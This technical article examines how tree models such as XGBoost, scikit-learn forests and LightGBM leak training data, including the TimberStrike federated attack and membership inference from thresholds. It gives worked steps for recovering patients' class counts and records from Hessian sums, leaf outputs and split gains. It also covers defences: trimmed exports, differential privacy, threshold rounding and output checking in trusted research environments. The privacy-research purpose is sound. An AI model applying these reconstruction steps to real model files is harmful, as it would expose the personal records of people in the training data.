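With the first three systems, the attacker can target one participant's records. In Flower's bagging mode, the trees arrive without participants' names, so the attacker first has to work out which trees came from the same participant. The attacker can use the Hessian sums for this too. Each participant trains on the same records every round, so its sums change little between rounds, and the attacker can link each tree to the closest match in the previous round. This reveals that certain records came from the same organisation, but not which one.

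NVFlare and FedTree expose only the combined data of all participants. This offers some protection, but the attacker knows their own records and could remove them. If there are only two participants, the remaining data would all belong to the other one.

Adding participants did not hide the data either. When Di Gennaro and colleagues increased the number of participants in FedTree from 3 to 30, the attack's accuracy fell slightly between 3 and 5 and then hardly changed. However many participants contribute, the summed histograms are almost the same as if one organisation had trained on all the data.

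### How much the attack recovered

In the main experiments, the team divided the data unevenly among three participants and trained models of 100 trees. They ran each system once at every tree depth from 3 to 8, using two public medical datasets. Stroke has 5,110 records and 11 columns, including the label, and most of the columns are categorical, such as type of work. Pima, a diabetes dataset, has 768 records and 9 columns, all numerical apart from the label.

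The team paired recovered records with real ones, as in the DRAFT tests, and measured the share of matching values. Categorical values had to match exactly, while numerical values could differ by up to 0.319 standard deviations, which is 3.8 years for age and 2.5 points for BMI in Pima, and 17 units for average glucose in Stroke. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage across the six depths.

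| System | Records exposed | Stroke, all 11 columns | Stroke, top 5 columns | Pima, all 9 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedXGBllr | One participant's | 84.3–87.5 | 88.9–95.6 | 65.9–68.2 |
| Flower bagging | One participant's | 76.0–82.6 | 83.8–91.1 | 56.6–64.8 |
| Flower cyclic | One participant's | 73.1–83.3 | 83.6–89.6 | 54.5–62.7 |
| NVFlare | Everyone's, combined | 82.1–86.9 | 86.6–94.1 | 64.4–67.9 |
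| FedTree | Everyone's, combined | 84.9–87.6 | 92.2–94.8 | 71.7–73.4 |

Across all 11 columns of the Stroke data, the attack reconstructed at most 87.63% of the data. The paper's abstract reports a range of 73.05% to 95.63%, but only the lower figure, from Flower's cyclic mode at depth 3, covers all the columns. The higher figure, from FedXGBllr at depth 5, covers only the five columns that matter most to the model. One of those five is the label, which the first phase of the attack is designed to recover directly.

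The model's most important features leak most because the trees split on them most often. They may also be the most sensitive, since a model that predicts strokes will rely on medical facts related to strokes.

The first tree alone was enough for 70–79% on Stroke. Later trees added an average of 7.2 percentage points on Stroke but only 2.0 on Pima. For both Flower modes on Pima, they made the average result worse because the attacker could not reliably identify the victim's trees. Limiting how many trees a partner receives is therefore a weak defence, at least if the partner still receives the first one.

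These percentages need some caution because the paper compares the full attack with its first phase but not with guessing. For a normally distributed feature, always guessing the average would score about 25% under this tolerance, and guessing the most common category can score much higher. The paper's description also counts an inferred range as a match if it overlaps the tolerance, but its formula compares single values, so it is unclear how strictly the team scored wide ranges.

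Fewer than 5% of the people in the Stroke data had a stroke, so the team balanced the classes by generating artificial records of stroke patients. If they balanced the classes fully, nearly half of the records were artificial. The published scores don't separate artificial records from real ones. The arithmetic of the first phase is exact for any data, but the percentages are a rough guide to how much of a real patient's record the attack would recover.

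### Adding noise to the histograms

FedTree can make its histograms differentially private by having each participant limit the size of every gradient and add Laplace noise to the sums before sending them. Its noise code was complete only for participants who hold different features of the same people, so Di Gennaro and colleagues extended it to their own setting. They tested it only on Pima, because the Stroke models already predicted so poorly that a further decline would not be visible.

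The table shows averages over the six tree depths. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The F1-score combines the share of actual positives the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| *ε* per histogram | *ε* for the whole model | F1-score | AUC | Recovered, all columns | Recovered, top 5 columns |
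|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 0.601 | 0.810 | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.536 | 0.781 | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 0.481 | 0.650 | 61.6% | 75.7% |
| 0.125 | 25 | 0.448 | 0.605 | 54.4% | 67.7% |

The mildest noise reduced the model's performance more than it reduced the share of data the attacker recovered. The strongest noise lowered that share by 18 percentage points but left the model not far above chance. At that level, an attacker would recover more by stopping after the first tree, which alone gave 60.3%, because the noise caused errors in the later steps.

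Even with the strongest noise, 54% of the values still matched, but without a score for guessing, it is hard to say whether that is a serious leak or mostly what anyone could get from knowing the typical patient. The formal guarantee was also very weak at every setting. The authors treat the budget per histogram as the relevant one because participants share histograms, but an attacker sees all of them. For the whole model, even the strictest setting adds up to *ε* = 25, which allows the probability of a given result to differ by a factor of about 72 billion when one record changes. The experiment suggests that a strong guarantee would ruin a model trained on a dataset of this size, but it doesn't show that such a guarantee would fail to protect the data.

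### Sending only the chosen split or leaf output

Di Gennaro and colleagues propose a different remedy for histogram-based systems such as FedTree, which is to stop sending *G* and *H* to participants at all. Training a node would work as follows:

1. Each participant sends the server a histogram of gradients and Hessians for each feature.
2. The server adds the histograms and calculates the gain of every possible split. It picks the best one or, if the node is to be a leaf, calculates the output.
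3. The server sends out only the chosen split or the leaf output.

The resulting model would be the same, so in theory the change would not reduce accuracy. Participants would no longer be able to see why the server chose one split over another. In NVFlare, where participants choose the splits, the server would have to choose them instead. The authors believe the change removes the leak that TimberStrike exploits, but they left testing it to future work.

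A calculation on the example tree, which is not from the paper, suggests that the leaf outputs still leak something. With *b* = 0.5 and *λ* = 1, a leaf with *n*<sub>1</sub> positives, *n*<sub>0</sub> negatives and *n* records in total satisfies

*v*/*η* = 2(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>0</sub>)/(*n* + 4)

Participants know *η*, so they can calculate the left side and look for whole numbers that fit.

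| Leaf | *v*/*η* | Combinations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Age below 60 | −14/11 | 7 negatives and 0 positives; 16 and 2; 25 and 4; … |
| Age 60 or over, BMI below 29 | 1 | 0 negatives and 4 positives; 1 and 7; 2 and 10; … |
| Age 60 or over, BMI 29 or over | −1/2 | 3 negatives and 1 positive; 8 and 4; 13 and 7; … |

No leaf has a unique answer on its own. But if the attacker knows that the training set had 15 records, perhaps from a project report, only one combination fits. The smallest options for the three leaves have 7, 4 and 4 records, which already add up to 15. The attacker then has the same counts and labels as before, without seeing a Hessian sum.

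The proposal works better on larger datasets. If the same three outputs came from a tree trained on 1,500 records, 3,111 combinations would fit that total. The outputs of large leaves also reveal less about their size. Small and large leaves with the same class shares have different outputs only because of the 4 in the formula, which comes from *λ*. One positive and three negatives give −0.5, and multiplying both counts by 10, 100 and 1,000 gives −0.909, −0.990 and −0.999. The values approach −1, so any rounding soon makes them indistinguishable. With *λ* = 0, they would all be exactly −1.

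Without rounding, however, the value of even a large leaf can reveal its class counts. A leaf with 67 positives and 29 negatives has *v*/*η* = 0.76. No smaller leaf fits this value exactly, and the next larger one that does has 196 records. A server that sends outputs at full precision therefore reveals more than one that rounds them, although rounding would change the predictions slightly.

A model of 100 trees also has hundreds or thousands of leaf outputs, all calculated from the same records. An attack that combined them might resolve much of the ambiguity, but the paper does not test one. The splits and the labels they separate would remain visible in any case, so a participant who receives the first leaf of the example tree still learns that most people under 60 in the training data were negative.

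### The same statistics in an ordinary XGBoost file

The first phase does not depend on federated training. It needs the base score, the Hessian sums, the leaf outputs, *η* and *λ*, and an ordinary saved model contains the first three. XGBoost's last published description of the file format requires every tree to include its statistics and has a field for the base score. The project stopped maintaining that description in version 3.2 but notes that the format itself did not change. Reading the values takes little skill, since XGBoost's demonstration script *model_parser.py* loads a saved model and prints each node's Hessian sum under the name "cover".

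The closest test of such a file used FedXGBllr, in which each participant trains a standard XGBoost model alone and then shares it. The attack recovered 84–87% of the Stroke values from those models. However, the attacker knew *η* and *λ*, because all participants agree on the settings.

The published format has no field for *η* or *λ*, but leaving them out is a weak safeguard because an attacker can first try XGBoost's defaults, 0.3 and 1. In the example tree, the attacker doesn't even need to guess. The Hessian sums give leaves of 7, 4 and 4 records. The two leaves of 4 have the same *H*, so their outputs, 0.30 and −0.15, differ only because of their labels. The excess of positives over negatives in the first must therefore be −2 times the excess in the second. With four records each, the excesses can only be 4 and −2, so the first leaf has four positives and the second has one positive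 and three negatives. For the leaf of 7, the only labels consistent with a *λ* of zero or more are seven negatives, and the equations then give *λ* = 1 and *η* = 0.3. Real trees are less tidy, but they have more leaves, and each leaf adds an equation with only one new unknown, a whole number of positives.

The details vary with how the developer trained the model:

- **Base score.** Since version 2.0.0, XGBoost can estimate it from the training labels, as XGBoost's *Intercept* explains, so it need not be 0.5. The attacker reads the stored value and uses that instead. If the estimate were simply the share of positives, 5 out of 15 in the example, each record would add 2/9 to the Hessian sum instead of 1/4, and the base score would itself disclose that share.
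- **More than two classes.** XGBoost trains a separate tree for each class in every round. The TimberStrike paper sets out a version of the attack for this case but doesn't test it, and assumes that all classes start with equal probability. According to XGBoost's *3.1.0 (2025 Sep 22)* (2025) release notes, the library now estimates and stores a separate base score for each class, so an attacker would have to adjust the formula.
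- **Numerical targets.** With squared-error loss, every record's Hessian is 1 in every tree. The Hessian sums are then exact record counts throughout the model.
- **Weights and sampling.** If the developer gave some records more weight, a Hessian sum is a weighted count. XGBoost saves the extra weight for positives as part of the loss settings, but not the weights of individual records. If each tree used a random part of the data, the sums cover only that part.

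Since version 3.1, XGBoost has also stored category names in the model file exactly as they appeared in the training data, so that it can encode new records in the same way. If a column listed employers or small villages, anyone who opens the file can read those names. Prediction uses these names, unlike the Hessian sums, so a developer who wants to keep them out of the file has to encode the categories before training.

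A developer who deletes the Hessian sums should also delete the other statistics. Suppose the example file keeps its leaf outputs and split gains, and the attacker knows *η* and *λ*. From the outputs alone, the two BMI leaves could have 4 and 4 records, 8 and 4, or 4 and 12, among other pairs. The gain formula in the TimberStrike paper gives 1.08 for 4 and 4, 1.25 for 8 and 4, 1.50 for 4 and 12, and more than 1.08 for every other pair that fits the outputs. The stored gain is 1.08, so the attacker can recover both counts. Base weights allow similar calculations, because each one is also a ratio of *G* to *H* + *λ*, but for a node above the leaves.

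## Exporting only the fields that prediction needs

In the last XGBoost example, an attacker recovered deleted counts from a statistic that the developer had left in the file. To avoid this, a developer can list the fields that prediction reads and write only those to a new file. Some file formats already store little beyond these fields, while others keep every surplus attribute.

### What each format keeps

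Each tree node in a scikit-learn forest has eight fields, defined in the source file *_tree.pxd*. Prediction reads five of them: the two child pointers, the feature index, the threshold and the direction for missing values. It ignores the impurity, the training sample count and the weighted sample count. A separate array holds the class shares of every node, but prediction reads only those of the leaves.

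The forest object around the trees contains the class labels, the feature names (if the training data had them), the training settings and the seeds. If the developer switched on out-of-bag scoring, scikit-learn also stores a prediction for every training record, averaged over the trees whose sample left that record out. An attacker can use the seeds to repeat the draws and find which trees left out record 17, about 37 of the 100. The stored prediction for record 17 is the average of the leaf outputs for that record in those trees, so it limits which leaves the record can have reached.

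Pickle saves all of this, and so does joblib, which uses the pickle protocol but handles large arrays more efficiently. skops is a safer alternative that restricts what code can run during loading, but it also restores the full scikit-learn object. scikit-learn's *Model persistence* guide recommends skops to users with security concerns, but the concern it addresses is malicious code. skops does not protect the training data from someone who reads the file.

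ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a format for running models outside the library that trained them. Its *TreeEnsemble* specification has fields for the tests, branches and leaf outputs, but none for impurities or split gains. One optional field, `nodes_hitrates`, describes the "popularity of each node" and serves only to speed up prediction. A converter could put training counts there, so a developer should check that the field is absent or has the same value for every node. Nobody can reconstruct the original Python object from an ONNX file, which is an advantage for privacy, although the scikit-learn guide lists it as a drawback.

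PMML (Predictive Model Markup Language) is an XML format from the Data Mining Group, an industry consortium. If a leaf lists its classes, the group's *Tree Models* specification requires a record count for each one. Gupta (2020), in *Probability score instead of class prediction Decision Tree Classifier sklearn2pmml*, posted a leaf exported from scikit-learn that showed two records of class 0 and three of class 1, but wanted probabilities instead. Villu Ruusmann, who maintains the exporter, replied that the specification did not allow this, and that one can calculate probabilities from counts but not counts from probabilities. Probabilities are therefore safer to publish.

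The PMML specification allows a workaround, because the record counts need not match the actual number of training records. An exporter could write 0.4 and 0.6 for Gupta's leaf without changing its predicted probabilities. However, some of PMML's options for missing values compare counts between leaves. For example, `aggregateNodes` adds up the counts of every leaf that a record might reach. In the 15-record example tree, a person with a BMI of 25 and an unknown age could reach the leaf with seven negatives or the one with four positives, so the prediction is negative. With proportions instead of counts, the classes tie at 1 to 1, and the software picks whichever class the file lists first. The counts are therefore unnecessary only if the model doesn't use these options.

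PMML also has optional elements that describe the training records at each node, hold model statistics, and store test inputs with their expected outputs for verification. If a developer uses rows from the training set as test inputs, the file contains those people's records in full.

Many teams store boosted trees in LightGBM's text format, though it can't store a scikit-learn forest. In one such file on Hugging Face, a tree has seven leaves with 781, 29,461, 5,310, 678, 8,505, 5,649 and 39,794 records, which add up to the root's count of 90,178. A LightGBM file also contains the lowest and highest value of each numerical feature, so the highest age in a hospital's file is the age of its oldest patient. IBM's *Source code for diffprivlib.models.forest* (2021), part of a differential privacy library, displays a privacy warning if it has to calculate such ranges from the data. A LightGBM file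 ends with a list of training settings, which can include the path to the training data if the developer trained from the command line.

| Attribute | Pickle, joblib and skops | ONNX | PMML | LightGBM text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node counts | Yes | Only if a converter puts them in the optional hit rates | Required where a leaf lists its classes, but can be rescaled | Yes |
| Impurities | Yes | No | No | No |
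| Split gains | Can be calculated from impurities and counts | No | No | Yes |
| Feature ranges | No | No | Optional | Yes |
| Feature names | If the training data had them | Only if used as input names | Yes | Yes |
| Out-of-bag predictions | If switched on | No | No | No |
| Training settings or paths | Settings and seeds | No | Name of the algorithm, optional | Settings, sometimes paths |

ONNX and PMML both allow custom additions, so "no" means only that the format has no standard field for the attribute.

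### Hiding an attribute in Python

Wrapping the forest in a class that offers only a `predict` method doesn't hide its counts from someone who receives the pickle file. Pickle saves the forest along with the wrapper, so the recipient can read the counts from the object's internal dictionary or directly from the file. The leading underscore in `_n_samples`, the attribute that holds the number of training records, is only a naming convention and doesn't prevent access.

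Removing a property from the class doesn't help if the file still contains the values used to calculate it. scikit-learn calculates `estimators_samples_`, which lists the records each tree used, and `feature_importances_` on request. Even if these properties were removed, a recipient could calculate the same results from the seeds, impurities and counts.

### A procedure for exporting a smaller file

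1. List the fields that the prediction function reads. For a scikit-learn classifier, these are each tree's child pointers, feature indices, thresholds, missing-value directions and leaf outputs, plus the class labels and the number of features.
2. Write those fields, and no others, to a new file.
3. Compare the predictions of the old and new models on test records and on inputs at or next to each threshold.
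4. Open the new file and check everything in it against the list.
5. Sign the new file, and keep the full model in restricted storage.

For the second step, converting to ONNX is often the easiest choice, although its converter does not support every scikit-learn model. If the recipient needs a scikit-learn object, *Optimize pickling disk space for deploying scikit-learn trees to production* (pavelzw, 2022) provides a script that saves only a tree's structure, thresholds and leaf outputs. On loading, the script sets the impurities and counts to zero because scikit-learn requires those fields to exist. IBM's library also builds scikit-learn trees with zeros in these fields and uses the trees for prediction.

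The script was written to save disk space, and it leaves two privacy gaps. It changes only how pickle saves the trees, so the surrounding forest object still contains the number of training records and the seeds. In the script's example, the forest's seed is 42, one of the first values an attacker would try.

The other gap affects classifiers from older versions of the library. The array of node values held absolute counts until version 1.4.1 replaced them with fractions, according to scikit-learn's *Version 1.4* (2024) release notes. The script would discard an older classifier's node counts but keep the class counts in every leaf. The developer can prevent this by dividing each leaf's values by their sum before saving.

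PyPI's *Slim Trees* page describes a package for scikit-learn and LightGBM that saves only the data that prediction needs. In the page's example, the package shrank a 1.2 GB forest to about a ninth of its size. Like the script, it produces pickle files, which can run code when a program loads them.

The third step needs inputs at the thresholds because ordinary test records may miss conversion errors. Suppose a converter turns the example tree's test "age below 60" into "age 60 or below". Everyone aged exactly 60 goes to the wrong leaf, but a test set without 60-year-olds would not reveal the mistake. Number formats can cause similar errors. ONNX allows 16-bit numbers, which would round an income threshold of 41,269.5 to 41,280.

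The test should also cover missing values and the largest trees. pavelzw's script dates from before scikit-learn stored a direction for missing values. If someone updated it by filling the new field with zeros, every record with a missing value would go to the right child. The script also stores child pointers as 16-bit integers, which can't exceed 32,767, so a tree with more nodes would get wrong pointers.

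For the fourth step, skops has a function that lists a file's contents without loading it, and Python's `pickletools` module can list the contents of a pickle file. Any array with as many entries as there were training records is worth checking, since it probably holds a value for each person, as out-of-bag predictions and sample weights do. Signing comes last because any later deletion would invalidate the signature.

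### Why list what to keep

A script that instead deletes a list of harmful fields goes out of date when the library changes. One written in 2025 to delete counts, impurities and seeds would leave in the per-record weights that scikit-learn forests can now contain, and the mistake would be easy to overlook because the predictions would still be correct.

A list of fields to keep can go out of date too, but the error is easier to detect. If a new version of the library needs another field for prediction, the reduced model will crash or give different predictions in testing. The developer can then add the field before releasing the file.

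Even a library's developers can overlook a harmful attribute. The tools in scikit-learn that turn text into numbers used to keep a list, `stop_words_`, of words they had discarded as too common or too rare. The project later removed the list because a rare word could be sensitive information from the training data, such as a password typed into a message. Because upgrading the library did not clean existing models, the project told users to retrain them or clear the attribute by hand. The list was only for inspection, so an export that kept only necessary fields would have left it out.

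### What the leaf outputs still reveal

Even without counts, the proportions of 0.75 and 0.25 in the example tree's mixed leaf are possible only if the leaf has a multiple of four records. Similarly, if a proportion in its simplest form has a denominator of 37, the leaf has at least 37 records. Storing proportions as 32-bit numbers does not hide this, because they are precise enough to distinguish any two fractions with denominators up to 4,000. Some converters divide each leaf's output by the number of trees, so that the prediction software only has to add the outputs. In a forest of 100 trees, 0.25 becomes 0.0025, but an attacker can recover the original proportion by multiplying by 100.

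The next table shows how much each choice of leaf output narrows the possibilities for the example tree, assuming the attacker knows that there were 15 training records and that no leaf is empty or tied.

| What the file stores for each leaf | Possible combinations of class counts in the three leaves |
|---|---|
| Class counts | 1 |
| Class proportions | 18 |
| Majority class | 1,218 |

If the export includes class proportions, the mixed leaf can have 4, 8 or 12 records, and the remaining 11, 7 or 3 can be split between the other two leaves in 10, 6 or 2 ways. If it includes only the majority class, each leaf can have any size and any minority smaller than half.

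However, storing only the majority class in each leaf can change a forest's averaged predictions. If three trees give probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 for a patient, the average is 0.57 and the forest predicts positive. If the leaves store only the majority class, the outputs are 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.33 and the forest predicts negative. The probabilities also become coarser, since a forest of 100 trees can produce only 101 different values.

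The effect depends on how the developer trained the forest. In fully grown trees, scikit-learn's default, most class proportions in the leaves are already 0 or 1, so little or nothing changes. In a forest with limited depth, most leaves may contain more than one class.

Rounding the proportions makes leaf sizes harder to infer but can change some predictions. If the file stores proportions to the nearest 0.05, the mixed leaf could have 4, 8, 11, 12, 13, 15, 16 or 17 records, or any number from 19 up. Each tree's output changes by at most 0.025, and so does the forest's average, so only predictions close to the cut-off can flip. Rounding hides the sizes of the smallest leaves least well, because few small numbers fit any given proportion.

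### What recipients lose

Recipients of the reduced model cannot calculate feature importances, which scikit-learn derives from the impurities and weighted counts. A developer can calculate the importances before export and publish them separately.

Continued training may also stop working. Scikit-learn can add trees to an existing forest with the `warm_start` option. This requires the training settings but not the old trees' counts, and reproducing the same new trees also requires the seed. Scikit-learn can't continue training from an ONNX file.

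Auditors lose useful information too. A bank's auditor might want to know whether a rule that rejects loan applicants rests on four past customers or 4,000. The bank can let the auditor examine the full model at the bank. The package page on PyPI likewise advises keeping the original file for analysis and deploying the smaller one.

Some explanation methods also need the counts. SHAP, a common one, divides a prediction among the features, which requires estimating what the model would predict from only some of them. The "path-dependent" version for trees makes this estimate using each branch's share of the training records as its weight. The table shows the calculation for a 66-year-old with a BMI of 31.

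| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 7/15 × 0 + 4/15 × 1 + 4/15 × 0.25 = 0.33 |
| Age only | 4/8 × 1 + 4/8 × 0.25 = 0.63 |
| BMI only | 7/15 × 0 + 8/15 × 0.25 = 0.13 |
| Both | 0.25 |

Learning the age raises the expected output by 0.29 if the BMI is unknown and by 0.12 if it is known, so SHAP assigns age the average, 0.20. The same calculation gives −0.29 for BMI. If the counts in the file are all zero, every weight becomes 0/0 and the method fails. Another version of SHAP uses background records instead of counts. The developer would have to supply those records, which should be artificial or public.

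### What the thresholds reveal

Prediction needs thresholds, which also depend on the training records. When scikit-learn splits on a numerical feature, it usually puts the threshold halfway between two neighbouring values among the records at that node. Whole-number data often produce half-integer thresholds such as 5.5 and 10.5, so pavelzw's script stores these in a special compact format.

Suppose three patients at a node waited 40, 47 and 60 days for treatment, and the tree separates all three with thresholds of 43.5 and 53.5. An attacker who knows that the patient just below the first threshold waited 40 days can calculate the next patient's wait as 2 × 43.5 − 40 = 47 days. Without knowing either wait, the attacker learns only the midpoint, which would be the same for waits of 41 and 46 days.

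Thresholds can also help an attacker work out who was in the training data. The tree sets its thresholds around the training records, so those records may lie at different distances from them than new records do. For example, the 47-day patient is 3.5 days from the nearest threshold, while a new patient who waited 44 days falls into the same range but is only half a day from a threshold.

Akbarian and Aminifar, in *Membership Inference Attack in Random Forests*, turned this into an attack in 2025. It works as follows:

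1. For a given record, follow its path through every tree and note the range that the tests allow for each numerical feature.
2. Find the overlap of these ranges across all trees.
3. Measure the distance from the record's actual value to the nearer and the farther end of the overlap.
4. Train a second model on these distances, using records whose membership is already known, to tell members from non-members.

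The attack doesn't use node counts, impurities or leaf outputs. Akbarian and Aminifar tested it on a forest that predicts whether patients survive colorectal cancer, based on 31,916 records from hospitals in São Paulo. The attack used only four of the forest's 25 features: age and three waiting times between consultation, diagnosis and treatment. Half the records in the attack's dataset were members, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Without bagging, the attack averaged about 75% accuracy over ten repetitions. Bagging lowered its accuracy, especially when each tree used a small share of the records. In a separate comparison of distances, members and non-members became easier to tell apart as the trees got deeper or more numerous.

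The attacker in this experiment knew a lot, because the second model was trained on roughly 5,600 known members and as many known non-members. A hospital that contributed part of the training data might have that many examples, but an outsider probably would not. The test was also balanced, and errors would matter more if most candidates were non-members. In one result, the attack identified 86% of members but wrongly labelled 35% of non-members as members. At those rates, if only 100 of 1,000 candidates were members, it would flag about 86 members and 315 non-members, so only about one in five flagged candidates would be a member. Since the experiment used a single dataset, it is unclear how well the attack works elsewhere.

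### Rounding the thresholds

For whole-number features, developers can reveal slightly less about the training data, without changing any predictions, by adding 0.5 to every whole-number threshold. A threshold halfway between 40 and 46 days is 43, while one halfway between 40 and 47 is 43.5. scikit-learn sends values up to and including the threshold to the left, so replacing 43 with 43.5 has no effect on whole numbers of days. If the developer does this throughout the model, an attacker who knows the 40-day patient can no longer tell whether the next one waited 46 or 47 days.

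Coarser rounding hides more but changes some predictions. If the developer rounds 43.5 and 53.5 to the nearest ten, they become 40 and 50. New patients who waited 41 to 43 days, or 51 to 53, then take a different branch than before. The leaf outputs may also no longer match the training records in each leaf, although the developer can recalculate the outputs. Akbarian and Aminifar did not test rounding as a defence, so it is uncertain how much rounding would reduce their attack's accuracy.

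Limiting the thresholds before training is usually better, because the algorithm can then choose splits and leaf outputs to suit them. NVIDIA's *RandomForestClassifier* documentation describes a forest that chooses splits from quantiles, which divide the records into groups of roughly equal size (128 by default). With about 24,000 training records, as in the cancer study, each group would contain nearly 190 people. A threshold would then reveal less about any two neighbouring patients, but the group boundaries would still come from the training data. Fixed cut-offs set independently of the data, such as every five years of age, avoid this, although which cut-offs the model uses still depends on the training records.

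Limiting the number of different thresholds during training may not reduce accuracy much. *Boosted Trees on a Diet* (ICLR 2026) describes a training method that rewards the reuse of features and thresholds. Combined with a more compact memory layout, it produced models 4 to 16 times smaller than LightGBM's with the same performance. The method was designed to fit models onto small devices, and smaller models are not necessarily more private.

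IBM's library picks its splits at random, as in the forests that Gorgé and colleagues attacked. The developer should supply the feature ranges from public knowledge, such as ages from 0 to 110, so that the thresholds don't depend on the training records. Because the trees can't adapt their splits to the data, they are likely to predict less accurately than ordinary trees of the same size.

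## Checking tree models before they leave a secure data environment

Many health services and statistics offices let researchers analyse confidential records only inside a trusted research environment (TRE), a controlled computer system that holds the records. Researchers can take results out only after the TRE's staff have checked them. A trained model counts as a result, so anyone who wants to use one elsewhere has to request its release.

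### How output checking works

Most TREs organise their safeguards under five headings called the Five Safes. Safe people have signed terms of use and promised not to re-identify anyone. Safe projects serve the public benefit, safe settings keep the data inside the system, and safe outputs reveal nothing about individuals. Safe data refers to the records, which can be very sensitive because the other safeguards are strong.

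Output checkers work independently of the researcher and apply rules of thumb with some judgement. A typical rule requires each published figure to be based on a minimum number of people. According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), the practitioners' handbook covers tables, graphs and regression results but not machine-learning models, and checking trained models is a recent practice.

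A model file is harder to check than a table because it is usually unreadable or too complex to judge by eye. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 14 British TREs and six in other countries, none of which had mature processes or tools for checking models.

### A fitted tree as a table

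A single decision tree is easier to check than most models. As Preen and Smith point out, it divides the training records the way a table does. Each leaf is a cell, and the node count is the number of people in it. The table shows the 15-record example tree in this form, with a minimum count of 5.

| Leaf | Negatives | Positives | Total | At least 5 records? | Both classes present? | Free of class counts from 1 to 4? |
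|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age below 60 | 7 | 0 | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Age 60 or over, BMI below 29 | 0 | 4 | 4 | No | No | No |
| Age 60 or over, BMI 29 or over | 3 | 1 | 4 | No | Yes | No |

Preen and Smith adapted three checks from the rules for tables and regressions. SACRO-ML, a free Python package for checking models before release, includes all three.

**Residual degrees of freedom** are the number of training records minus the number of fitted parameters. TREs typically require at least 10 for regressions, because a model with almost as many parameters as records can memorise them. SACRO-ML's *Source code for sacroml.attacks.structural_attack* counts two parameters per split (the feature and the threshold) and, for each leaf, one fewer than the number of classes. The example tree has two splits, three leaves and two classes, which gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 parameters. With 15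 training records, it has 15 − 7 = 8 residual degrees of freedom, so it fails the check because 8 is below the usual minimum of 10.

For a forest, the package adds up the parameters of all the trees. A two-class tree with *L* leaves has *L* − 1 splits and therefore 3*L* − 2 parameters. A forest of 100 such trees with 50 leaves each has 14,800 parameters, so it needs at least 14,810 training records to pass. This is an average of about 300 records per leaf, far more than most forests have.

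The **smallest group size** check comes from k-anonymity, the rule that no published figure should describe fewer than *k* people. The two leaves with four records fail at *k* = 5, and all three leaves fail at *k* = 10.

A forest has no single set of cells, so SACRO-ML groups the training records that receive identical predicted probabilities and measures the smallest group. But a fully grown forest without bagging normally gives every training record a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so each group is a whole class. The forest then passes, even though DRAFT recovered every training value from forests of this kind.

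**Class disclosure** occurs when belonging to a group reveals a person's class. Anyone who knows that a 45-year-old is in the example data can tell from the first leaf that the person's label is negative. Preen and Smith flag a model if it gives any record a class probability below *k* divided by the training set size. Here the limit is 5/15 = 0.33, and the lowest probabilities in the three leaves are 0, 0 and 0.25, so all three leaves fail.

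A zero can also be harmless, or even a study's main finding, for instance if nobody with a certain gene had the disease. A variant of the check therefore ignores zeros and looks only for small class counts, as in the table's last column. Differential privacy gives limited protection against class disclosure because its guarantee weakens as the group grows. At *ε* = 1, the probability of producing a given model can change by a factor of up to 2.7 if one record changes, but up to 1,097 if seven do.

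In SACRO-ML's code from late 2025, this check mistakenly overwrites each group's class counts with the next group's, so it tests only the last group. The example tree still fails because its last leaf fails, but in a larger tree the check could miss a problem in any other leaf. Before relying on the check, a TRE should try its installed version on a small tree with known counts.

### Minimum leaf size as a release rule

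Researchers can comply with the group-size rule by setting a minimum leaf size before training. With a minimum of 5, the tree can no longer use BMI to split the eight people aged 60 or over in the example, because two leaves would need at least ten people. All eight stay in one leaf, with five positives and three negatives.

The new tree has only four parameters and its smallest leaf has seven records, so it passes the first two checks. It still fails both versions of the class check, because one leaf has no positives and the other has only three negatives. It also makes three errors on the training records instead of one. For the 66-year-old with a BMI of 31, the predicted probability rises from 0.25 to 0.63, which changes the result from negative to positive. The loss of accuracy is usually smaller with thousands of records, because many useful splits leave large groups on both sides.

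XGBoost's closest equivalent, `min_child_weight`, sets a minimum Hessian sum instead of a minimum number of records. With a yes-or-no label and no record weights, each record adds at most 0.25 to that sum, so a setting of *w* guarantees at least 4*w* records per leaf. The default of 1 guarantees only four, the number in the example's two small leaves, while 1.25 guarantees five.

A minimum leaf size protects less in a forest than in a single tree, because an attacker can compare trees. Suppose one tree has a leaf for people under 60 with seven negatives, and another has a leaf for people under 62 with seven negatives and one positive. Both leaves meet the minimum. But if both trees used every training record, an attacker can subtract the first leaf's counts from the second's and learn that exactly one person in the data is 60 or 61 and that this person is positive.

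Statisticians have long been concerned about differencing, in which someone compares overlapping tables to infer details about people counted in only one of them. Several models trained on the same data carry a similar risk, so checkers need a record of earlier releases as well as the latest file.

### What SACRO-ML does

The package's wrappers are modified versions of common model classes, and a researcher uses them in place of the originals. SACRO-ML's *Source code for sacroml.safemodel.safemodel*, also from late 2025, handles a release request as follows:

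1. The wrapper compares the training settings with a file of recommended limits. If the minimum leaf size is 1, for example, it warns that the recommended minimum is 5, and it can correct the setting before training.
2. After training, the wrapper keeps a copy of the fitted model.
3. When the researcher requests release, the wrapper checks the settings again and compares the current model with the copy. This would reveal that someone trained with a minimum leaf size of 1 and changed the setting to 5 afterwards.
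4. If the researcher supplies the training and test data, the package runs simulated attacks.
5. The package saves the model and a report for the output checkers.

One of the simulated attacks trains a classifier to tell the model's outputs for training records from its outputs for unseen ones. Another, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), trains many "shadow" models, some with a given record and some without it, then tests which group's errors on that record look more like the real model's. An attribute inference attack tries to work out a missing feature of a known person. SACRO-ML's *Introduction* recommends keeping 30–50% of the data out of training for these tests, with a minimum of 20%.

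The same page shows part of a report that names the researcher and the type of model, states that the minimum leaf size of 1 is below the recommended 5, and recommends "Do not allow release". The alternative recommendation is "Proceed to next step of checking", so even a model that passes needs a human decision. In the late-2025 code, the recommendation depends only on the settings and the comparison with the saved copy. A model could get the favourable recommendation even if a simulated attack succeeded, so the checker has to read the attack results separately.

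The comparison also protects better against mistakes than against deliberate deception, because the researcher controls the object that contains both copies and could pass the check by making the same edits to both. A TRE that doubts a request can retrain the model from the researcher's code.

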